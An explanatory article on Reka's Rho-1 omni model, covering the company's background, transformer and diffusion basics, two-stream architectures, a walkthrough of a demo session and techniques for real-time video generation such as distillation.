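# Rho-1: Reka's 19-billion-parameter model for text, images, video and robot control

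## What Reka released, and the background needed to follow it

Rho-1 is an artificial intelligence model from Reka, a research company in San Francisco. It is a single neural network that takes in text, images and video, and produces all three as well as actions for a robot. Reka released it on 5 October 2026 as a research preview. It has 19 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the network computes. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up about 38 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large data-centre chip.

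A modality is a kind of data, such as text or video. According to Reka's announcement of the release, *Rho-1* (2026), most AI systems that handle several modalities are pipelines, in which a central model plans the work and hands parts of it to specialist models, such as one for drawing and another for animation. Reka objects that every handoff takes time and that each specialist receives a narrow request without the rest of the conversation. An omni model such as Rho-1 does the whole job in one network. As a demonstration, Reka published a recorded session in which a user asks for an aerial view of a striped lighthouse and has Rho-1 draw a box around the lighthouse. The user then has Rho-1 turn the picture into a video from an approaching drone, change the weather in the video to a snowstorm, and describe the differences between the two clips. Reka states that no other model or outside tool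 was involved.

Reka had not made Rho-1's weights public when gen-ai.news published *Reka Releases Rho-1* (2026), so outsiders could not download the model and run it themselves. The article gives no price, and Reka's site invites visitors to request a demo. Reka has been more open with Reka Edge, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters that anyone can download and that businesses with less than $1 million in yearly revenue may use commercially. An outsider who doubts one of Reka's figures for Rho-1 cannot rerun the test without Reka's cooperation. That includes the preview's most striking figure, gen-ai.news' report that a faster variant returns a 5.3-second video clip in about one second.

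Reka's Rho-1 is unrelated to the language model of the same name in *Rho-1* (2024) and to Rho-alpha, the robotics model in Microsoft's *Advancing AI for the physical world*.

### Reka's path to Rho-1

Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Meta founded Reka in 2022. The models it became known for took in images and video but did not generate them. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Reka team, 2024) introduced three models that accept text, images, video and audio. Reka later raised the length of video that Flash could handle from up to a minute to three to five minutes, long enough for a customer to find a scene in footage by describing it. The model card for a more recent version of Edge lists images or video plus text as the input, and text as the output.

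In 2024 Snowflake, a data-platform company, considered buying Reka for $1 billion, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. The deal fell through, and Reka moved away from frontier models (those meant to compete with the strongest available) towards software that businesses use to search and question their own images and video. In July 2025 Snowflake, the chip maker NVIDIA and others invested $110 million in Reka at a valuation of over $1 billion, up from about $300 million in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal* (2025). Reka then had 50 employees, and its flagship model, Flash, had 21 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025). Rho-1 is therefore slightly smaller than the model Reka was promoting a year earlier, even though it has to generate images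 and video and control a robot as well as understand its inputs.

Much of Reka's expertise in generating video seems to have come from Moonvalley, a Toronto startup founded in 2023. Moonvalley trained its video models on licensed material to avoid copyright disputes, and had raised $154 million. Its main product, Marey, was a video generator for professional filmmakers and brand designers, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. On 7 May 2026, The Information reported that Reka was acquiring a video-generation startup. DigitalToday, citing that report, identified the startup as Moonvalley and described an all-share purchase. Reka announced the deal on 9 June and called it a merger. Through it, Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski, who had worked at Google DeepMind on models that became Google's video generator, Veo, joined Reka's research leadership. Reka released Rho-1 four months after the announcement,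 so they had time to shape the model, but it is hard to judge from outside how much of it is their work.

In its 11 June press release on the merger, Reka (2026) said the combined team would concentrate on a "World Language Action Model", or WLAM. Reka described an omni model that learns from egocentric video (footage from the viewpoint of the person doing a task) and other recordings of the physical world, simulates what might happen in order to plan, and turns what it perceives into robot movement. By August, Reka's research page was promoting a collection of more than 10,000 hours of egocentric footage of household tasks, the sort of material such a model would need. Rho-1 broadly fits this plan, since it generates video and outputs actions from one network. But Reka introduces it as an "omni-reasoning model", and it is unclear whether Rho-1 is the WLAM under a new name or a stage on the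 way to it.

The merger notice lists autonomous defense, intelligent robots, wearables and media as uses for Reka's models. The list covers the models in general and predates Rho-1's release by four months, so it is better evidence of the markets Reka wants than of what the preview can do. Reka did not explain in the notice what "autonomous defense" would involve.

### The basic concepts

Rho-1 combines techniques that researchers developed largely separately for language, pictures and robots. Reka's versions may differ in detail from the standard ones.

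A token is the unit that the network processes. In text, it is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, so "lighthouse" might become "light" and "house". Images are usually cut into small squares, each of which is a token. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later family of Microsoft robot models that use squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a camera view of 256 by 256 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 tokens. Each token then becomes a list of numbers (3,072 in the language part of Microsoft's models). Once words and image squares are lists of the same length, one network can process them in one sequence. Rho-1 also treats robot actions this way, according to gen-ai.news' *Reka AI's omni-model Rho-1 handles text, images, video, and robot control* (2026).

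The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It passes the tokens through a stack of similar layers, called blocks. The central operation in each block is attention, which moves information between tokens. The block computes three lists of numbers from each token's numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the block compares its query with the key of each token up to that point. It does this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so a larger total means a better match. The block then turns the totals into shares that add up to one, and uses them as weights to average the tokens' values.

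In the sentence "The lighthouse has red stripes, and the drone flies toward it," a trained network might give "lighthouse" a share of 0.7 and "drone" 0.1 when updating the token "it", with the rest spread over the other words. The updated numbers for "it" then carry mostly information about the lighthouse. A small network next processes each token separately, and the following block repeats both steps with different weights. After the last block, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next.

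Without the KV cache ("KV" for key and value), this routine would repeat a lot of computation. In a standard language model, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software can store them. Suppose a conversation has reached 1,000 tokens and the answer will take 100. Without the cache, the network would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 to produce the next, and so on up to 1,099, for a total of 104,950. With the cache, it processes the original 1,000 tokens and each new token except the last only once, for a total of 1,099. The cache takes up more memory with every token, and each new token has to be compared with more stored material.

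In Rho-1 the cache also does the job that messages between models do in a pipeline. Reka's diagram labels it the model's "state", and shows text, boxes, images and video all going into it and coming out of it. The snowstorm edit could therefore draw on the stored results for the earlier clip directly, where a separate video editor would have received a file and a sentence of instructions. (Two sets of weights, one for understanding and one for generation, share the attention in Reka's design.)

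A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and a few seconds of video contain many times more. Image generators therefore usually work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture. One widely used scheme shrinks that 512-pixel image to a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers in total, a forty-eighth of the original. A decoder, usually a trained network, turns the latent back into pixels. This process loses some fine detail, which is one reason small lettering often comes out garbled in generated pictures. Video models commonly compress across time too, since neighbouring frames are nearly alike.

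Rho-1 makes new latents by diffusion, which removes noise from a whole image or clip at once over many steps, rather than adding one token after another as a language model does. To train a diffusion model, researchers mix varying amounts of noise into real latents and adjust the weights until the network predicts well the direction from the noisy latent to the clean one. To generate, the software starts from pure noise, gets a prediction from the network, moves the latent a little in that direction, and repeats.

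Bagaria and colleagues write out the version called flow matching, a close relative of classic diffusion. During training, the network receives a mixture of a clean value *a* and noise ε, given by *t*ε + (1 − *t*)*a*, where *t* runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (all clean). It learns to predict the difference ε − *a*. If the clean value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the difference is −1. Generation starts at −0.2, and each of ten steps subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference, which raises the value by 0.1 until it reaches 0.8.

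A network that predicted perfectly could remove the noise in one step. Real networks need several because many pictures are compatible with the same initial noise, so the best first prediction points towards a blur of all of them. As the image takes shape, fewer pictures remain possible and the prediction sharpens. Each step requires at least one pass through the network, so the number of steps largely determines how long a viewer waits for a clip.

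Reka wants generated video to be more than footage, and understanding that goal requires the idea of a world model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* broadly defines a world model as one that predicts a future state of the world, given an action or a stand-in for an action, such as a sentence. The prediction may be images, video, or something more abstract, such as the positions of objects. For example, given a camera frame with a mug between the open fingers of a robot's gripper and a command to close them, a good world model should produce frames in which the fingers stop at the sides of the mug and hold it. The mug example comes from NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, where the company (an investor in Reka) argues that models built to produce text about images never learn this kind of physics. Rho-1's drone clip already counts as a world model's prediction under this broad definition,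 because it was generated from a starting frame and an instruction. The prediction may still be physically wrong, even if the clip looks convincing.

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns a robot's observations and instruction into actions. The input might be two camera views, the arm's current position, and a command such as "Pull out the red wire", which Microsoft used with Rho-alpha. The output is a short sequence of movements. For pretraining, Bagaria and colleagues wrote each movement of one arm as ten numbers: three for how far the hand should shift, six for its orientation, and one for the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes the next sequence.

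A policy doesn't have to contain a world model. Many policies go straight from the picture of the wire to the movement of the hand, without predicting the next frame. But policies and world models can use much the same methods. Microsoft's models compute arm movements by starting from noise and refining it in ten steps, using the same arithmetic as the example above. So it is at least plausible that a network that has learned to denoise video could also learn to denoise movements.

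## How one network handles text, images and video

### What counts as an omni model

An omni model is one neural network that takes in several modalities and produces several. People also use the term for models that produce only one. NVIDIA's glossary page *What Is an Omni-Model?* includes "omni-understanding" models, which accept text, images, audio and video but output only text. Rho-1 meets the stricter definition because it also outputs images and video.

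Among models that only partly combine text, images and video, the most common are language models that can read images but not generate them. Reka's Flash 3 is one example. Reka (2025) reported training it on millions of hours of licensed video and billions of images, but it outputs only text. If a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, the model can only describe one or write drawing code for another program to run.

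A pipeline fills this gap by sending a written request to a separate image generator, but developers can also connect the two networks more tightly. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this design an external diffuser. The language model outputs a short series of latent tokens (lists of numbers that need not correspond to words), and a small trained connector feeds them to a diffusion model. Because both models already work on their own, the combination needs little further data, and it can score well on standard image benchmarks. Its weakness is that the narrow connection can lose information. If a conversation has grown to 5,000 tokens and the connector passes on 64, those 64 have to hold everything from the conversation that the diffusion model needs. Deng and colleagues expect this loss of information to matter most in long exchanges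 that mix images and text, which is the kind Reka chose to demonstrate.

In an omni model, the part that makes images can attend to the whole conversation in every block of the transformer. Some systems are harder to classify. *G²TR* (2026) describes the 4-billion-parameter InternVL-U as a language model that reads images, with an added head specialised for generating them. Whether that counts as one network or two depends on how much of the language model's internal state the head can use.

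### Inside Rho-1

Reka's diagram in *Rho-1* shows three kinds of input. Text tokens represent the user's words and the model's own, visual tokens represent images and video, and noisy latents represent the image or clip the model is generating. All three pass through a stack of blocks, each with an understanding stream and a generation stream joined by shared attention. After the last block, a text head predicts the next token, a diffusion head predicts how to turn the noisy latents into clean ones, and a decoder converts the finished latents into pixels.

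Two published models have nearly the same layout as Rho-1 and are documented in far more detail. One is BAGEL, the open model that Deng and colleagues built at ByteDance. The other, described in NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), is a family of models for robots and vehicles that also handles sound and actions. They show how a design like Reka's normally works, though Rho-1 may differ in places.

In both models, a picture can enter the network in two forms. One encoder was trained to match pictures with text, so its tokens mostly represent what the picture shows, such as a striped tower on a cliff. A second encoder produces the latents, which keep the colour and texture that the decoder needs to redraw the picture. Each latent token in Cosmos 3 covers 32 by 32 pixels across four frames. One second of video at 24 frames and 512 by 512 pixels therefore takes 6 × 16 × 16, or 1,536 tokens, compared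 with about 19 million numbers for the raw pixels.

This double encoding may be unnecessary. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta and New York University with a single encoder for both understanding and generating pictures. An encoder built for understanding beat the usual latent encoders at answering questions about pictures, as expected, but also at generating them. Reka's diagram labels the images and video that the model reads only as "visual tokens", which would fit either one encoder or two.

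The type of each token decides which weights process it. In BAGEL and Cosmos 3, text and the tokens from the understanding encoder go through the understanding stream, and latents go through the generation stream. Each stream has its own weights for computing queries, keys and values, and its own feed-forward network (the small network that processes each token separately after attention). The streams meet only in the attention step. With U for understanding and G for generation, the rule in *Cosmos 3* is:

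understanding output = attention(*Q*ᵤ, *K*ᵤ, *V*ᵤ)

generation output = attention(*Q*G, [*K*ᵤ; *K*G], [*V*ᵤ; *V*G])

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and the square brackets join two lists end to end. If the prompt has 50 tokens and the image has 256, each image token's query is compared with 306 keys, 50 from the prompt and 256 from the image. The last prompt token's query is compared with only the 50 prompt keys. Image tokens can attend to one another in both directions because a picture, unlike a sentence, has no natural order.

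In this scheme the prompt affects the picture, but the half-made picture never changes the prompt's keys and values, so they stay the same through all the denoising steps. The software can compute them once and keep them in the KV cache. If the picture did affect them, the network would have to process the whole conversation again at every step.

In a conversation like Reka's, the user may ask about a picture the model has generated, so the model also needs to use images when it produces text. When BAGEL finishes an image, it replaces the noisy latents in the cache with clean ones and adds tokens from the understanding encoder. Later text can attend to both. In Cosmos 3, the understanding stream can't attend to latents, even clean ones, so a question about a generated picture would require feeding the picture back in through the understanding encoder. Rho-1's single shared state sounds closer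 to BAGEL's approach.

Sharing attention between text and video can cause faults in the generated video. Transformers need a code for each token's position, and NVIDIA at first numbered the latents directly after the last word of the prompt. The first frames of generated videos had excessive colour and a checkerboard pattern, especially in the largest model. NVIDIA suspected that the cause was the last word and the first frame having almost the same position code in time, so it left a gap of 15,000 positions between them.

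Reka argues that a model with no seams between its components can be optimised from end to end. In these designs, that is true of the transformer but less true of the parts around it. ByteDance and NVIDIA both took the encoder and decoder for latents from existing image or video models, and kept the encoder's weights fixed while training the rest. If such a decoder blurs small lettering, training the transformer won't fully fix that.

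In a two-stream model, each token uses only some of the parameters. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, but only 7 billion process each token. The smaller of NVIDIA's two released Cosmos 3 models has 16 billion and was developed from a transformer with 8 billion. If Rho-1's streams are likewise equal in size, each token would pass through roughly 9.5 billion of its 19 billion parameters. The hardware would still have to hold all 19 billion in memory, but each token would require only as much computation as in a model half the size.

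### Training one network on two objectives

Training software measures the network's error as a number called the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A model that writes text and denoises images normally has two losses. The formulas below are the usual ones, but Reka's training method may differ.

For text, the standard loss is next-token cross-entropy:

text loss = −[ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

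Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of a real text, and *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability the network gave the actual second token after processing the first. If the text continues with "stripes" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11.

For images and video, the flow-matching loss compares the network's prediction with the true difference between noise and clean latent. With *a* for the clean latent, ε for the noise and *v* for the prediction, it is:

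image loss = average of ‖*v* − (ε − *a*)‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean that the software squares the error in each number and adds up the squares. The average runs over many images, random noise and random noise levels. In the earlier example, the clean value was 0.8 and the noise −0.2, so the right answer was −1. A prediction of −0.7 is off by 0.3 and adds 0.09 to the loss. (Tong and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same squared error.)

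Training then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ × text loss + λ₂ × image loss

Tong and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 3. With the figures above, the total would be 0.69 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.96. The weights matter because the two losses measure different things on different scales. Too small a λ₂ would let the text loss dominate the adjustments and make the images worse, while too large a value would make the writing worse. Tong and colleagues chose their values to keep joint training stable, and nothing suggests that 3 is right for other models. *Show-o2* (2025) likewise pairs a next-token loss for its language head with a flow-matching loss for its image and video head.

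Tong and colleagues also hide the prompt in a random tenth of the training examples, so that the network learns to denoise without one. When generating a picture, the software compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but each denoising step requires two predictions.

To hold Reka's lighthouse conversation, a model needs the right form of training examples as well as the right losses. Captioned images teach the network to draw from a description, but they teach it little about changing an earlier picture while keeping part of it. For BAGEL, Deng and colleagues therefore added interleaved data from web pages and video, in which text and several images alternate. Video is useful because neighbouring frames show the same scene with small changes, much as an edit does. They list about 5.1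 trillion training tokens, of which roughly half are captioned images for learning to generate and 1.6 trillion are interleaved.

Reka says it trained Rho-1 from scratch. BAGEL and the released Cosmos 3 models started with the weights of an existing language or vision-language model copied into both streams. Training from scratch requires more training because the network has to learn language as well as images, but it means Rho-1's abilities don't come from another company's model.

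### Three ways to combine the modalities

Using two streams takes a fair amount of computing resources, and simpler solutions exist. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, represents everything as discrete tokens. Its image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, then finds the closest match in a fixed table of such lists, called a codebook. The match's position in the table becomes the token. A picture is then a sequence of whole numbers, like a text, so the network can learn both with the next-token loss alone, and engineers can reuse existing language-model software.

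The rounding loses information. If the codebook has 8,192 entries, every patch of every picture has to become one of 8,192 standard patches. Generation is also slow because the model adds one token at a time. A picture of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 sequential passes, while the diffusion models of Tong and colleagues refine all of a picture's tokens together in 25 steps. Deng and colleagues also judge pictures generated one token at a time to be worse than those from diffusion models.

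*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single set of transformer weights but represents images as continuous latents instead of codebook tokens. The network trains with a next-token loss on text and a diffusion loss on images. While generating text, it can output a special token that marks the start of an image. The software then appends patches of pure noise, runs the denoising steps, adds an end marker and returns to generating text.

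To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues trained models using Chameleon's method, with the same data and computing budget as their Transfusion models. Transfusion matched Chameleon's image quality with less than a third of the computation, its caption quality with about a fifth, and its text performance with 50% to 60%. The text result surprised the researchers, since both methods treat text in the same way. Chameleon's transformer differs from Transfusion's in a few other ways, so the codebook may not explain the whole gap, but Transfusion had the advantage in every combination of text and images they tried.

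Transfusion's weakness is that it uses the same weights for two purposes, so an adjustment that improves image denoising may slightly worsen word prediction. Deng and colleagues measured the effect with three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The first used one set of weights for everything, the second had separate feed-forward networks for understanding and generation, and the third duplicated all the weights, which gives the two-stream design. All three did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The two-stream version ended with the lowest generation loss by a clear margin, and it was generally best in understanding too, although the curves there were noisier.

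Those results favour a design like Rho-1's, with some reservations. Deng and colleagues tested only small models and limit their conclusion to that scale. They compared training losses, which are less informative than a comparison of finished pictures. The two-stream model also had about twice as many weights in memory as the single-stream version. A developer who is short of memory rather than computing time might reasonably prefer a single-stream model of the same total size.

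Tong and colleagues found that giving text and images separate feed-forward networks was enough to improve text prediction, image generation and question answering over a fully shared network. Their model stores 2.3 billion parameters but uses 1.5 billion per token, so it needs about 50% more memory than a shared model.

*Uni-ViGU* (2026) offers a reason for separating the feed-forward networks and sharing attention. Attention relates tokens to one another, so it can connect the word "lighthouse" to the patches that show the tower, which helps the model both describe the tower and draw it. Feed-forward networks process each token alone, and a word needs different processing from a patch of noisy sky. Deng and colleagues got better results with full duplication, which is consistent with this explanation because an image token in a two-stream model can still attend to every word, even though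 separate weights compute its query, key and value.

A network can also have more than two streams. *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses separate feed-forward weights for three jobs. The network first generates a rough plan of the image as discrete tokens, one after another, and then denoises the pixels directly with that plan as a guide. This returns to discrete tokens for the composition, where rounding should do less harm, and removes the latent decoder.

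### The lighthouse session, turn by turn

Reka's recorded lighthouse session shows what passes through the shared state, but not how fast the model runs. Reka shortened the waits for playback and showed the denoising as the eight passes of a faster version of the model. The description below takes details of the mechanism from BAGEL and Cosmos 3 where Reka's labels leave them unclear.

The user first asks for a low aerial view of a red-and-white lighthouse on a rocky headland at midday. The state then holds only that request. The text head writes some reasoning about the composition and a "shot plan", a fuller description of the picture, and both join the state. The generation stream then starts from noise and attends to all this text while the diffusion head guides the denoising. The decoder produces the pixels, and the finished picture joins the state as image:0.

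Writing a plan first lets the model interpret the request in text, where language models are strong. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a user wants a statue surrounded by the national flower of the country that invented sushi. BAGEL identifies the flower as cherry blossom in its reasoning before it starts on the image. A plan can also introduce errors. Reka's user asked for a low aerial view, meaning one from a low height, but Rho-1 wrote "low-angle aerial view" in its plan. In photography, a low angle usually means that the camera looks up at its subject.

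In the second turn, the user asks for a box around the lighthouse. The understanding stream has to use the picture's tokens in the state to match the word "lighthouse" to the right part of image:0. Reka's diagram lists boxes among the text outputs, along with reasoning and answers, so the text head alone produces the box. Models usually write a box as numbers giving the positions of its edges, which ordinary software then draws as a rectangle. The generation stream is not used, and only the short reasoning and the box are added to the state.

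Next the user asks for an animation in which the drone slowly flies toward the lighthouse. The opening frame is image:0, taken from the state. Rho-1's text head writes a new plan, which also has the drone descend as it approaches, though the user didn't request this. The diffusion head then produces the clip. In *Cosmos 3*, the generation sequence starts with the clean latents of the starting image, followed by the noisy latents of the later frames. Denoising changes only the noisy latents, so the opening frame stays the same. The finished clip is added to the state as video:0.

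The fourth request, the hardest, is to add a heavy snowstorm, with snow settling on the rocks and grass, while keeping the lighthouse, the house and the camera movement exactly the same. The model must read all of video:0 from the state and select, patch by patch, what to keep. The text head again generates reasoning and a plan, and the diffusion head generates a second clip, video:1, which is added to the state alongside the first.

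Cosmos 3 has a related function that turns a simplified video, such as one showing only outlines or distances, into realistic footage. The simplified video's clean latents come before the new video's noisy latents in the sequence, but both start from the same position in time. Each noisy patch therefore has the same position code as the patch at the same place and moment in the simplified video, which makes it easy for attention to match them. Rho-1 could carry over the drone's path in this way without describing it in words.

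Rho-1's reasoning in this turn includes a small white building beside the lighthouse. The user had mentioned a house but not its colour. The colour probably came from the picture or the clip, which a shared state is supposed to make possible. It may also have come from an earlier shot plan, since the published transcript includes only the beginning of each plan.

In the last turn, the user asks what changed between the two videos. The state holds both clips and all the text so far, and the text head writes the answer. Its reasoning mistakenly puts snow in the first video ("the first video was clear, sunny, with falling snow"). The final answer correctly describes a clear, sunny day and a blue ocean in the first video, and falling snow and a muted, overcast tone in the second.

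The design may explain why the model mixed up the two clips. Both show the same scene from the same path, so many of their tokens should be nearly alike, and a query for the weather in one clip may also draw on the other. This is only a guess, since language models also make such mistakes when no images are involved. Reka argues that the shared state helps the model follow a conversation, but here the model briefly lost track of which clip had the snow.

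The correct answer is also limited evidence that Rho-1 compared the videos. The user's previous message had asked for a snowstorm and for snow on the rocks and grass, so Rho-1 could have written most of its answer from that message alone. A better test would have been to ask about something nobody had mentioned, such as whether the waves had grown or the house had lost a window.

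## Generating video in real time

Reka shortened the waits in its lighthouse recording, so a viewer can't tell how long the user waited for a clip. Waiting half a minute is only a nuisance for someone who wants a short film, but it would make the model useless for someone flying a drone through a generated landscape, or for a robot that has to predict the outcome of a movement before making it. Speed also changes how people work. *Frameboy* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, argues that people who wait minutes for each clip have to plan every camera movement carefully, while people who see the result at once can experiment because a bad idea wastes almost no time.

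### Three measures of speed

A system generates video in real time when it makes video at least as fast as people watch it. At 24 frames per second, it must produce a frame every 42 milliseconds or so on average. Companies also use "real time" for systems that react quickly, which is a different property.

Speed relative to playback is the length of a video divided by the time it takes to generate. A model that makes a 10-second clip in 5 seconds has a speed of 2. If the speed is below 1, playback of a continuous video eventually catches up with generation and the picture freezes.

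The delay before the first frame is the time between the user's request and the first image on the screen. It can be long even for a fast model, because diffusion usually refines all the frames of a clip together and finishes them at the same time. A model that generates a one-minute clip in 30 seconds runs at twice real-time speed, but the user still waits 30 seconds to see anything.

Once the video is running, the delay before a new instruction takes effect matters. Suppose a system makes video in segments of *L* seconds, needs *g* seconds to generate each one, and starts each segment as late as it can without leaving a gap. An instruction can only change a segment that the system hasn't started, so its effect appears on screen after *g* seconds if it arrives just before the next start, and after *L* + *g* seconds if it arrives just after. Two systems that both generate video five times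 as fast as it plays can therefore have different delays. With five-second segments that take one second each to generate, the delay is between 1 and 6 seconds. With half-second segments that take a tenth of a second each, it is between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds.

Generating video ahead of playback can make steering less responsive. A 20-second buffer protects the viewer from interruptions, but a new instruction then takes at least 20 seconds to appear unless the system discards the buffered video.

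### Making a video in segments

Most video diffusion models make clips of a fixed length, and every frame can attend to every other, including later ones. This bidirectional attention helps keep a clip consistent because the model generates its beginning and end together. But it also prevents the model from showing the beginning before the whole clip is finished, or letting the user change the ending halfway through.

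*Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes how Runway, a company that makes video generators, built an interactive model. Its engineers first fine-tuned an existing model for video and sound to follow timed instructions. The resulting model followed them but was too slow, and because it was bidirectional, it couldn't continue a video from what had come before. Runway then trained it further into an autoregressive model, which generates each part of a video from the earlier parts. The new model has no fixed clip length.

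Reka built an autoregressive system too, around a 30-billion-parameter video model that came before Rho-1. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes it as a continuous stream, available to customers in a closed beta. The model generates a short segment from a text instruction, then the software gives the last frame back to the model as the starting point for the next segment. If the user types a new instruction, the next segment follows it but still starts from the old frame, so the scene changes without a cut. In Reka's demonstration, the first instruction sets up a view from a cliff top over a calm sea at night, the second lightens the sky near the horizon, and the third brings up the sun.

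A sunrise over a calm sea is an easy case for this method because a single frame contains nearly everything the model needs to continue. But a still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so the motion may change abruptly where two segments meet. A single frame also leaves out anything outside the camera's view. If the camera turned away from a lighthouse for a whole segment and then turned back, the model would have to generate a new lighthouse from the text.

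Keeping more of the past solves these problems but takes more computing time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, an interactive world model from 2025, generates video frame by frame. Several times a second, it has to take account of the growing history of everything generated so far (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant information from a minute earlier.

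NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 compresses video to one token for every 32 by 32 pixels and four frames. At that rate, a second of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames per second takes about 5,500 tokens, and a minute takes about 330,000. A model would have to search all of them for every new frame, unless its developers limit how many past frames it can use. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute.

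Rho-1's shared state could hold earlier clips in the same way, which would give it a longer memory than Reka's 30-billion-parameter model gets from one frame. Searching that memory would take more computation as it grew. Small errors can also accumulate into drift, as in any autoregressive model, because each new output is based on earlier ones.

### Why diffusion is slow

Each denoising step needs at least one pass through the whole network, and Reka's 30-billion-parameter model originally needed over 100 passes for each segment. This was partly because of guidance, the two-pass technique that Tong and colleagues used to make pictures follow their prompts.

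The second pass uses either no prompt or a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid, such as blur. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = *v*₋ + *w* × (*v*₊ − *v*₋)

Here *v*₊ is the prediction with the user's prompt, *v*₋ is the prediction with the negative prompt, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one number in the latent with the user's prompt and 0.3 with the negative prompt. At a strength of 4, the guided prediction is 0.3 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 1.1. At a strength of 1, the formula returns 0.5, so the second pass has no effect. With 50 steps and two passes per step, a segment takes 100 passes.

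Developers can save some of this work without retraining the model. Many values inside the network barely change from one denoising step to the next, so the software can store them in a cache, separate from the KV cache, and reuse them. Reka considers the gains modest and hard to rely on, because how much work can safely be skipped depends on the video.

Tests of another video model, MiniMax-H3, give a somewhat better idea of how much engineers can speed up a model without changing the number of steps. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) reports that more efficient software ran the model 1.85 to 1.95 times as fast as a widely used library, without approximation. Approximations raised the speedup to as much as 6.24 times but changed the videos, which scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1. The changed videos aren't necessarily worse,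 but a user who wants the same output would have to settle for the smaller speedup.

### How distillation cuts the steps

To speed up generation much further, developers reduce the number of steps. They can't simply use bigger steps with the original model, because its first prediction points towards a blurry mix of many possible pictures.

Suppose the original model moves one number in a latent from 0 to 0.8 in four steps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. If the software reused the first prediction for all four steps, the number would reach only 4 × 0.05, or 0.2.

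Distillation trains a second model, the student, to make the whole jump. The student usually starts as a copy of the original model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the researchers let the teacher run through its steps from some starting noise, record where it ends up, and train the student to get there from the same noise in a single step:

distillation loss = average of ‖student's result − teacher's result‖²

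If the student's result is 0.7 and the teacher's is 0.8, this number adds 0.01 to the loss.

The student can learn to do in one step what the teacher needs many steps to do, because the student's task is easier. When the teacher's steps add no further randomness, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, and the student only has to learn which one. One step is often too few for good video, so the student takes several, each replacing many of the teacher's.

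The same training can also build guidance into the student's weights. The researchers run the teacher with both passes and train the student to match the guided result, so the student needs only one pass per step. If the teacher used 50 steps with two passes each and the student uses eight steps with one, the number of passes falls from 100 to eight. Users lose some control, because a student trained in this simple way has one guidance strength and negative prompt built in, while the original model lets them change either for every video.

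Reka worked with NVIDIA's engineers on the distillation and ran it with FastGen, an NVIDIA software framework. The methods Reka lists for FastGen include consistency models, distribution matching and self-forcing, which differ mainly in what the student model has to match.

A consistency model learns to map every point on one of the teacher's paths to the same clean result. Researchers can train the student to give the same output for two neighbouring points on a path, so they don't have to run the teacher all the way to the end every time.

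In distribution matching, the student's videos have to resemble the teacher's as a group, but the student doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's video for a given noise. The usual method compares two networks, one that models the teacher's videos and one that models the student's, and adjusts the student to make its videos more typical of the teacher's. This gives the student more freedom, but it may produce a narrower range of videos than the teacher.

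Self-forcing addresses a problem specific to continuous video. A model trained only to continue real footage isn't exposed to its own errors until someone uses it. Self-forcing has the student continue its own generated video during training, so that it learns to carry on from slightly faulty frames. This should slow drift, although it can't prevent every error from carrying over.

### Reka's 30-billion-parameter model

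Reka distilled its video model in several stages and measured an end-to-end speedup of 11.8 times. The finished system produces 720p video at 24 frames per second on one node of NVIDIA H100 chips, which were already a generation old. A node is a single server, typically with eight H100s. This speed is an achievement for a model of this size, but a single viewer's stream could occupy up to eight data-centre chips, which would be expensive.

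The 11.8-fold speedup suggests that roughly eight or nine of the original 100 passes remain, assuming that passes took up all the time and each takes as long as before. If distillation made the whole difference and the final system only just keeps up with playback, the original model would have needed up to 12 seconds of computing for each second of video.

At that speed, delays in the surrounding software start to matter. Suppose that moving data and turning latents into pixels takes half a second for each five-second segment. That is less than 1% of the total time if the segment takes a minute to generate, but 10% if it has to be ready in five seconds. Reka therefore also built its own software for running the model, based on the open-source project vLLM-Omni. Reka's version manages the stream as one continuous job, accepts new instructions while the video is running, and spends less time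 passing data between processes.

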